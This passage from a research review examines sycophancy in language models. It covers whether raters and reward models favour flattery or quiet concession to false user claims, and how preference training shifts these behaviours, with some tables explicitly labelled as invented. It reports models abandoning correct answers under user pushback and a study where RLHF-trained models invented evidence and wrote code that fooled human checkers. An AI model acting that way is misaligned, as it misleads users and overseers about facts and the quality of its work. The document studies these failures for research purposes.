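The researchers have released their code, so others could run a reanalysis that covers both. It would take the pairs in which the user's claim was invalid or unsupported, and add a label for whether each reply praised the user. The model of raters' choices could then be

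$$P(y \text{ beats } y')=\sigma\big(\theta_t-\theta_{t'}+\gamma\,(h-h')+\delta\,(hc-h'c')\big)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the appeal of a reply's type, *h* is 1 if it praises the user, and *c* is 1 if it concedes the claim. The letters with a prime refer to the rival reply. The difference between θ for implicit and for explicit validation would show whether raters prefer concessions that are less open. Praise would add γ to the score of a correction and γ + δ to the score of a concession. The quiet-concession hypothesis needs γ + δ to be negative, and it also needs an unpraised concession to outscore the corrections. If praise helps both kinds of reply, the flattery hypothesis fits better.

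Such an analysis would have to account for the length of each reply, and in Chatbot Arena for the model that wrote it. It would also need to distinguish carefully between implicit and explicit validation. In a test on 99 held-out examples, the judge's remaining errors were concentrated among neighbouring types, especially these two. If the two types were equally common and the judge mistook a fifth of each for the other, a true difference of ten points between their win rates would appear as six. Human graders could recheck the pairs that set an implicit validation against an explicit one. About 800 such pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference.

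### Gentle wording and accepted premises

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating manner from substance, but doesn't check whether users were right. It introduces a benchmark for what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive preservation of a user's "face", which is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. GPT-4o labels each reply on three yes-or-no measures: whether it validates the user's emotions or perspective, whether it gives indirect suggestions rather than clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing without questioning it.

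The researchers applied these measures to preferred and rejected replies in four existing datasets. They pooled 1,445 advice queries from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and analysed 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF separately. (UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, so the pooled figures do not reflect human taste alone.)

| Share of replies with each behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
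|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepted framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

In both samples, preferred replies were significantly more validating and more indirect than rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accepting the user's framing. The effects are small. If the labels of the two replies in a pair were independent, a validating reply to an advice query would beat a non-validating one about 55% of the time, and an indirect reply would beat a direct one about 54% of the time, or 56% in HH-RLHF. Two replies to the same prompt probably resemble each other, in which case the true preferences are somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

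*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, classes validation and indirect language as expression, and accepted framing as substance. Its analysis of 1,404 advice queries found the same pattern, with higher rates in preferred replies only for validation and indirect language.

Raters did not reward accepted framing, which counts against the quiet-concession hypothesis. Of the three measures, it is the closest to a silent concession, such as helping with the church talk without questioning whether glass flows. Given the sample sizes, any reward is unlikely to exceed two or three points. But raters did not punish accepted framing either, so training on their choices would not stop a model from passing over false premises if it already does. On the benchmark's own advice questions, current models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared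 with 60% for people.

The reward for validation is weak evidence for the flattery hypothesis, because the measure covers much more than flattery. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that it counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. "It's understandable that you're upset" would count, though it isn't flattery in the way that telling someone they have a scientist's eye is. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a cruder error, in which judges counted validation of someone else in the story as validation of the user. The researchers also had to tell the judge not to infer indirectness from warm language alone.

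*FIGS* tested the framing measure on replies in different styles and found that it often flagged correct replies as well as flattering ones, so it did not separate the two. A measure this noisy could miss a real preference for false premises. The gap between 18% for the pooled advice queries and 88% for current models on the benchmark is also surprisingly wide. The questions may differ, or the judge may treat them differently.

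Yang and colleagues analysed preference data by measuring activity inside the models rather than relying on LLM judges. They took multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion, and computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not. They used this difference as a "sycophancy direction" and scored texts by how far each moved the model's activity along it. In the preference data for three families of open models, chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones. But the examples used for instruction tuning, which comes before the preference stage, had similar average scores in two of the families, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

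The direction also seems to respond to tone. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". One was a set of mathematics problems, including a problem about a Mr Johnson taking his children to the pool. The lowest-scoring datasets were drier and more factual. A chosen reply may therefore have scored higher because it was more cheerful, even if it conceded nothing.

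## How do reward models score each style?

Preference datasets contain only the replies that people compared, and two replies to the same prompt usually differ in many ways. A reward model can score any text, so researchers can write the replies themselves, changing one property while keeping the prompt fixed, and compare the scores. For example, they could test how a compliment affects the score by scoring the plain correction about the church windows with and without "What a brilliant question!"

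However, it is hard to change only one property of a reply. Adding a compliment also makes it longer, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that extra length alone can raise a reply's score with one reward model and lower it with another. An older reward model chose a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 84% of the time when a language model had padded it out. For a newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate fell from 81% to 56%. A test of compliments that doesn't control for length could therefore suggest that one reward model rewards flattery and another penalises it, when they actually differ in how they score length.

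### Agreement without praise

Shapira and colleagues tested agreement on quiz questions and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. The researchers then scored all 128 with three open reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

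Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models. The figure doesn't show how large the gaps were, so we can't tell from it whether agreeing replies scored higher or lower on average across all prompts. Agreement also wasn't always a mistake, since one of the listed prompt templates has the user suggest the correct answer, and a sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

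Neither instruction mentioned praise. In the printed example, a user thinks muscle can turn into fat without exercise. The agreeing reply starts with "Yes, you're basically right" and explains how this supposedly happens, while the other starts with "Actually, the correct answer is No". These replies resemble the neutral-toned concession and the plain correction about the windows. But Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style. Part of the measured gap could be a preference for that style.

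Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using replies of the form "The answer is X," which differed only in the answer they gave. They tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. The multiple-choice questions covered mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer.

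| Reward model | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

This is the clearest evidence that reward models can favour concession even when tone plays no part. The replies had no praise or warmth and were about the same length, yet a suggestion from the user made a wrong answer score higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Three of the five reward models still preferred the right answer most of the time. Results also varied by subject, with the Skywork-Llama model favouring the user's mistake on 51% of mathematics problems but only 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set.

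The right-hand column shows how often each reward model kept its correct answer when the user suggested the same one. Every model had already chosen the correct answer to these questions, so the suggestion should have changed nothing. The DeBERTa model kept its choice only 60% of the time. Its scores seem to shift when the prompt changes at all, so some of its 63% may be instability rather than deference. The Allen Institute's model kept 99.6% of its correct choices when the user was right but favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, which is much harder to explain as instability.

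A one-line answer is a poor example of a correction, though, because it gives the user no reason to change their mind. An older experiment suggests that explaining the mistake greatly affects the score. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran their 266 misconceptions through the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The convincing endorsements scored higher than a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

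The endorsements had an unfair advantage in that comparison because Sharma and colleagues had picked them with a related reward model, effectively selecting text that reward models score highly. Even so, good explanations clearly helped the corrections. The rates that Fein and colleagues found might therefore be lower if the correct replies included explanations, although the incorrect ones could then include them too.

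### Do the scores predict what selection will do?

A gap between staged replies is useful only if it predicts what happens to the replies a model writes on its own. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score. The candidate replies came from a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.

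As N increased, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user rose where the staged replies had favoured agreement and fell where they had favoured correction. The theory predicts this direction for weak training pressure, but the earlier examples showed that a few exceptional replies can reverse it under strong pressure.

Part of this success was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning replies. But the two sets of replies came from different models, and the second set was generated without instructions to agree or correct. So the result shows that a reward model's treatment of staged agreement carries over to more natural replies.

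Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and found the latter more sycophantic. They used existing open-source releases of both, so the comparison does not show that any of their three reward models would have caused the increase.

### Why removing agreement does damage

If reward models favour agreement, one obvious remedy is to find the part of their internal activity that represents agreement and delete it. Fein and colleagues tried this. They took the average activity in a reward model's final layer for replies that adopted the user's answer, and subtracted the average for replies that gave another answer. The difference is a direction, **p**, scaled to length 1. For each new reply with activity **h**, they removed the component along that direction before calculating the score:

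$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The method worked fairly well for simpler biases, such as a preference for confident wording, but it reduced useful agreement much more than harmful agreement. The researchers measured how often a wrong suggestion changed a reward model's correct answers (harmful agreement) and how often a right suggestion fixed its incorrect ones (useful agreement). In a rough, simple average of their published results across the five reward models and four sets of questions, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38%, while useful agreement fell from 51% to 27%.

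In one case the remedy made both problems worse. On mathematics questions, the Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions 76% of the time before the remedy and 89% after it, and the rate at which right suggestions corrected its mistakes fell from 96% to 28%.

This happens because these models represent agreement with a user who is right in much the same way as agreement with one who is wrong. The direction encodes whether the reply matches the user's answer, so deleting it removes the reward for both kinds of agreement. A user's suggestion can also be informative, especially on a question the reward model would otherwise get wrong.

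Fein and colleagues looked for a more selective direction by training a simple classifier on the reward models' activity to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Similar classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1. Any penalty based on a probe for agreement will face this difficulty unless the probe can also detect whether the user is right.

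### Do reward models like flattery more than people do?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and models on replies that were agreeable in both tone and content. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o then rewrote an answer to each to validate the user's view and mirror their language.

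A rewrite can also introduce unrequested changes, such as a different sentence rhythm or order of points. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the agreeable answer a second time to remove the agreeable language, and compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o edited both, so its unrequested changes should have affected them about equally.

In this test, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, and four open reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. Three general-purpose language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

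The human result is less informative than it looks. Three people judged each pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1% after leaving out ties and three-way splits. They counted a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives

$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=0.75$$

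The judges therefore agreed about as often as chance would predict. They may have been indifferent, or they may have had strong but opposite tastes. Either way, the majority's verdict on a particular pair was close to arbitrary, so the reward models' disagreement with it on 40.6% of pairs is weak evidence of a fault in the models.

The rewrites also mixed stance with tone. In the printed example, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise. The agreeable reply includes the line "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. This is flattery without concession, because the user has not made a claim. A rewrite that validated the opinion about modern art would be closer to a concession, although it would not concede a fact. A reward model that scored concessions higher and compliments lower could produce the same overall rate as one whose scores depended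 on neither.

The LLM judges' strong preference matters because developers often use language models in place of human raters. Written principles do not reliably correct it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 behaviours that a language model could score, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively soft feedback. They then asked language models to rank replies using the constitution as a guide, and fitted a reward to the rankings as a weighted sum of 89 of those scores. The reward included an incentive for sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it.

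Their measure of sycophancy is unusually relevant to quiet concession because it can count a reply as sycophantic even if the reply contains no compliments. A grader compares the reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance has changed. The rubric scores soft feedback separately, so the weight on sycophancy should mostly reflect the change in substance. But behaviours in a weighted sum like this often overlap, so the weight on one depends on which others are included.

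Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that judges can favour agreement over correction when their instructions emphasize principles such as supportiveness or social harmony.

### Scoring all four replies

None of these experiments scored all four combinations of stance and tone. Doing so would take little effort, because many reward models are public and the test needs no new human ratings. It would need several hundred false claims, each with its own version of the four replies.

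The replies would have to be equal in length, but adding a compliment makes a reply longer. Vennemeyer and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, where they combined agreement and praise in replies about simple sums. Some of their replies without praise have a lukewarm remark instead, such as "That's a passable question." A tester could do the same with a more neutral sentence, such as "This question is about old window glass", because faint praise can sound like an insult.

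The compliments should also resemble those that models actually give. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise for an insight was the most common kind, appearing in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model. Praise for the user's ability appeared in only 8.1% to 15.0%. Most test items should therefore use a compliment like "That's an insightful observation" rather than "You clearly have a scientist's eye", which praises ability.

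The corrections and concessions must also sound equally confident. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the rate at which reward models chose them over incorrect ones fell by about 23 percentage points on average. If a tester wrote polite, hesitant corrections and confident concessions, a preference for confidence would be mistaken for a preference for concession. Having several language models write the replies would also help, because the same study found that reward models tend to favour the style of particular language models.

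Suppose that the average scores come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Neutral demeanour | Complimentary demeanour | Effect of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrects the claim** | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| **Concedes the claim** | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| **Effect of agreement** | −0.1 | −0.6 | |

Agreement costs 0.1 in a neutral tone and 0.6 when it comes with praise. The difference between those two costs is the interaction:

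$$(0.7-1.3)-(0.9-1.0)=-0.6+0.1=-0.5$$

In the additive model from earlier, the appeal of agreement and the value of the compliment both cancel out of the interaction. This leaves $-k(d_F-d_N)$, which is negative if compliments draw attention to errors.

However, the correction with praise scores highest, as in the earlier invented example, and would gain most from training. If all four replies started out equally common, a training pressure of 5 would raise the share of corrections with praise from 25% to 71% and cut the share of neutral-toned concessions to about 10%.

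Other results would point to different conclusions. The table below sets some invented alternatives beside the first case.

| Pattern | Plain correction | Correction with praise | Neutral-toned concession | Concession with praise | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Quiet concession wins | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Praise always costs | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
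| Praise always helps | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Agreement always helps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Praise excuses the error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | +0.4 |

The first two patterns have the same interaction, but only the second would make quiet concession more common, so we cannot answer the question from the interaction alone.

Quiet concession also ranks first when praise always lowers the score, but that pattern would reflect the general distaste for flattery described earlier. If praise always raises the score, training produces flattery without changing the balance between true and false answers. If agreement always raises the score, training produces more concessions in both tones, in the same proportions. In the last pattern, the compliment makes a false answer more acceptable, and the most openly sycophantic reply gets the highest score. That result would be the hardest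 to reconcile with the quiet-concession hypothesis.

The pattern might also change with the claim, as the fourth hypothesis predicts. The filter that Fein and colleagues used would help to test this. It checks whether the reward model scores the true answer above the false one when the user expresses no opinion. A tester could then analyse the claims that pass this check separately from those that fail. A false claim that already scores above the truth might earn a high score in any tone.

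Raw scores are not comparable between reward models. Fein and colleagues found that, on average, the Allen Institute's model scored good replies on RewardBench 2 2.8 points higher than bad ones, while the larger Skywork-Qwen model scored them 10.7 points higher. An interaction of −0.5 would be substantial for the first model but minor for the second, so a tester should report it as a fraction of the model's average gap between good and bad replies.

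The comparison between the plain correction and the neutral-toned concession may be both the most important and the hardest to settle. If the interaction and the score difference between these two replies each vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 2, about 125 claims would give an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of −0.5. Detecting the 0.1-point difference between the two replies with the same probability would take about 3,100 claims.

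## How does each style change as training proceeds?

Testing only a finished chatbot cannot show whether training on ratings made it concede more often. Several groups have therefore tested the same model at successive stages of training, or trained it under controlled conditions. They mostly measured agreement rather than compliments, so readers often have to infer whether the agreement was quiet or openly flattering.

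### Agreement before any ratings

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) found that larger language models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer. In one set of questions, users gave their own opinion before asking for the model's. One user, "Alice", was a researcher who disagreed that most recent work on text generation was on the wrong track. Agreement grew with model size but hardly changed with the number of RLHF steps. It appeared even at zero steps, in a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If that result were general, training on ratings would neither create nor remove this form of agreement.

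In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test with OpenAI's models and reported the contrary result in a post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that much of this disagreement comes from measuring two behaviours under one name. They tested 13 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, in five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. For each question, Yao and colleagues measured how far the model's own answer led the option that a user suggested, in log-odds, with and without the suggestion. The difference is the push:

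$$\text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the user's opinion reduces the original answer's lead to zero or below. For example, if the right answer leads by 2 in a base model and the user's opinion takes away 3, the model switches. A trained model that starts with a lead of 6 and loses 4 keeps its answer, even though the user's opinion influenced it more.

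Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, so a simple count of changed answers made the trained models look more independent than they were. The base models already moved towards a user's claim and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. But much of this movement had little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

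The second behaviour appeared only after the model had given an answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, but every later checkpoint dropped it more often than its own base model did. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where their confidence was lowest, and still dropped between 6% and 52% on the fifth of questions where it was highest. Objections that named an alternative were much more effective at changing correct answers. "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of the trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61% to 100% when it came in reply to the model's answer.

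A one-letter answer can concede to the user but has no room for a compliment. Post-training adds this quiet kind of concession, though not necessarily at the preference stage. Tülu 3, an open model, gave way most often after instruction tuning and less often after preference optimization, so it would be wrong to blame the ratings for such concessions in the finished model. In OLMo 2, another open model, the rate rose at every stage.

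### Three forms of sycophancy under one reward model

In 2023, during work on Anthropic's Claude 2, Sharma and colleagues looked at whether training favoured some forms of sycophancy over others. They tracked three forms. In feedback sycophancy, a model comments more favourably on an argument if the user claims to like it. In answer sycophancy, a user's hint changes the model's answer to a factual question. In mimicry sycophancy, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model discusses it as that poet's work without correcting the user, although it can identify the real author when asked.

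Sharma and colleagues optimized against the reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They first used best-of-N selection, with up to 32 replies from an older Claude model, and then tracked the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 itself. In a separate experiment, they tracked another Anthropic assistant, with 52 billion parameters, as it trained against a different reward model.

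| | Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, 52B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | No fall reported | Rose | Rose |
| **Answer** | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| **Mimicry** | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Feedback sycophancy is the closest of the three styles to flattery, and it is the only one that rose in both training runs. The other two are closer to quiet concession, and each rose in only one run. In one of them, a sample reply to a mistaken hint says "Yes, you are correct" and then gives the wrong element in sodium bicarbonate, with no praise. Mimicry is quieter still, because the model never comments on the mistake. This early evidence slightly favours the view that training selects for flattery over quiet agreement.

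The evidence only slightly favours one style over the other. GPT-4 graded the feedback by whether it was more positive than the model's comments without the hint, so a dry "this is a strong argument" would count as much as gushing praise. The quality of an argument is also partly a matter of opinion, unlike the authorship of a poem. Sycophantic feedback may have increased because reward models penalise sycophancy less for opinions than for facts, rather than because of its tone.

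The difference between the first two columns is harder to explain. Best-of-N chooses among replies to the test prompts themselves, so it shows fairly directly what the reward model prefers on them. On factual questions and misattributed poems, the replies it picked were less sycophantic on balance. Reinforcement learning changes the whole model by training it on a different mix of prompts, and a habit rewarded on some of them can spread to poems. The starting models also differed. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends on the details of optimization, and note that some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

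They also built a comparison reward model by adding an exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model's parameters stayed the same, but best-of-N selection with this version gave consistently less sycophantic replies. The original reward model evidently distinguished many of the sycophantic replies from the truthful ones, but its scores gave that difference too little weight unless a user had asked for the truth.

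Strong selection by a reward model can reduce concession on average and still leave most of it in place where errors are hard to spot. Sharma and colleagues had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each misconception they tested. Selecting among these with the Claude 2 reward model made the replies more truthful overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, the top-scoring reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

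### Rewarding a model for not correcting people

These runs used whatever preferences the reward model happened to have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead set the preferences by changing an LLM judge's written instructions.

The researchers started with 3,602 names of values, such as courtesy and empathy, from a catalogue based on real conversations with AI models. A language model rated how likely a judge that gave too much weight to each value would be to reward sycophancy. For 200 promising candidates, it then predicted which of two replies such a judge would prefer in 20 test cases. The researchers chose 20 values with distinct meanings from those most likely to favour the sycophantic reply. Because they deliberately selected for sycophancy, the results can't show how often ordinary instructions lead judges to reward it.

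Another language model wrote a grading rubric for each value, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric, which prioritized the value's opposite. Under the social harmony rubric, the best replies "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The suppressed version rewards willingness to disagree and correct. Neither includes praise as a criterion. A judge applying the social harmony rubric would give high marks to the neutral-toned concession about the church windows, and could mark down the plain correction as contentious.

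The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, once with each of the 40 rubrics and once with a neutral judge. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, the judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but the training did not use the human choices in those datasets. After up to 1,000 training steps, each version replied to the same 3,328 test messages, and a separate grader, which did not see the rubrics, checked the replies for inappropriate agreement. The table gives the average for the emphasized rubrics minus the average for the suppressed ones.

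| Training step | Inappropriate agreement | Agreeability, from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 points | +0.02 |
| 250 | +1.07 points | +0.05 |
| 500 | +1.66 points | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 points | +0.17 |

By the end of training, models trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies, against 36.93% for those trained with the suppressed ones. The emphasized rubric gave the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The rate with the neutral judge was 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from emphasized rubrics raising the rate and one-third from suppressed rubrics lowering it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap varied in direction. Values such as clinical precision reduced inappropriate agreement.

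Three points is a modest effect for rubrics that openly discourage correction, though the effect was still growing when training stopped. More than a third of the neutral model's replies already contained inappropriate agreement, far more than any rubric added.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report how many of these replies were omission, implied validation or open validation, and they did not count compliments, but their two measures allow a rough check on what changed. If the extra inappropriate agreement accounted for the whole rise of 0.17 in agreeability, each additional case would have had to score almost 6 points higher (0.17 ÷ 0.0295), enough to go from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It is more likely that many other replies shifted a little, for instance from a blunt correction to a gentle one. Training with the rubrics seems to have made the model more tactful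 as well as more likely to concede.

The largest gaps were for the rubrics on supportiveness (5.98 points), narrative integrity (4.66), social harmony (3.97), and responsiveness and user compliance (3.73 each). Only the supportiveness rubric rewards encouragement. The other four reward replies that accept the user's account, avoid corrections or do as the user wishes. The mentorship rubric, which is full of encouragement and confidence-building, was the only emphasized one to finish below the neutral judge. Rewarding concession apparently doesn't require rewarding warmth. With this many test messages, though, each gap is uncertain by about two points either way, and the order of the rubrics could easily change in a second run.

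### Training one thing and getting another

In the earlier calculations, each kind of reply had its own score, so training could raise the score for friendly corrections without raising the score for concessions. A real model uses the same parameters for every kind of reply, so what it learns about tone can also change what it says about facts.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to give warmer replies and compared them with the originals. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported in an announcement of the results that the warm models were 40% more likely than the originals to validate a user's false beliefs.

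The warm examples were not supposed to contain new mistakes. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style. They first ask for all facts and technical accuracy to be preserved, and they also rule out greetings, emojis and much extra length. They ask for warmth through caring language, reassurance and a friend's informality. But they also ask for "acknowledging and validating their feelings", and a model could start validating beliefs as well.

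This complicates the hopeful case in which training favours friendly corrections. Training a model to be friendlier may also make it concede more, even though no rater asked for that. Those concessions would be warm rather than quiet, which would support the flattery hypothesis more than the quiet-agreement hypothesis. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change a model's praise with almost no effect on its agreement, but they did so by intervening directly on its internal activity. Ordinary training is much less precise, so their experiments do not rule out this side effect.

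(A comparison with the original model also mixes the effect of warmth with any side effects of retraining. Separating them requires a version retrained in the same way to sound cold.)

Quiet concession can also spread indirectly. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, through its post-training. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for an immediate correction. The models could reply only with a letter, so tone again had no role. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference optimization. The rate stayed about the same after a final stage of training on checkable tasks.

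The preference data contained hardly any examples that could have rewarded giving in. Only 4% of the preference pairs involved more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. Chosen replies agreed with a stance the user had taken about as often (5.9%) as rejected ones did (6.4%). When exactly one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time. If the preference is assumed to be the same in every such pair, the bias statistic is ln(0.106/0.894), or about −2.1, which is strongly against concession.

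Blank and colleagues trace the increase to which models wrote the training replies. In nearly half of the pairs, the chosen reply came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The developers assumed the large model's reply was better without comparing the two. Under the same 11 challenges, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to more than a third. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's replies counted as better, lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 such pairs of models, the ratio of their two rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

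The trained model apparently learned the difference between its two teachers, including a habit that almost none of the examples showed. This is compatible with the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, which concerns replies that the starting model writes to a given prompt. Here other models wrote the replies, and the behaviour changed on another kind of prompt. A developer could therefore audit a preference dataset for concessions, find that the labels penalise them, and still end up with a model that concedes more. Greenblatt had guessed that sycophancy might rise without raters favouring it. It did here, though through a different mechanism from the one Greenblatt described.

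Preference optimization doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, whose developers had a GPT model judge replies from a varied pool, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. The result also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 already accepted it 97.5% of the time after instruction tuning, so preference optimization had little room to raise the rate, which ended at 96.7%.

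The checkpoints that both groups tested are public, so an experimenter could ask each one about false claims such as the one about glass, let it answer in full sentences, and count all four kinds of reply. They could then compare the ratio of quiet to effusive concessions before and after the preference stage. If both kinds became more common but the ratio stayed the same, that would fit a general reward for agreement. A rising ratio would better fit a specific reward for quiet concession, although Blank and colleagues' result shows that neither outcome would prove what raters liked.

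### Training for errors that people miss

The quiet-concession hypothesis assumes that training can lead a model to make errors that raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check a model's work before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to check the answer and could consult the text. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for being right.

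| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of all outputs that evaluators approved also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. This wasn't because evaluators made less effort, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

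The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried. None of these changes involves flattery. Training on the first task reduced *d*, the chance that a rater notices an error, from 0.59 to 0.35. In the earlier additive model, *d* was a fixed property of a style, but Wen and colleagues' result suggests that training can lower it by favouring the most persuasive of many wrong replies.

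This experiment bears on whether people notice errors. It is not evidence about concession to users, because the models were defending their own mistakes and no user had expressed a view. It also leaves open whether agreement itself appeals to people. Evaluators who accepted a bad argument gained nothing from hearing it, whereas someone who believes that glass flows may enjoy being told so. The experiment did not compare tones either, so a flattering model might have misled the evaluators just as well.

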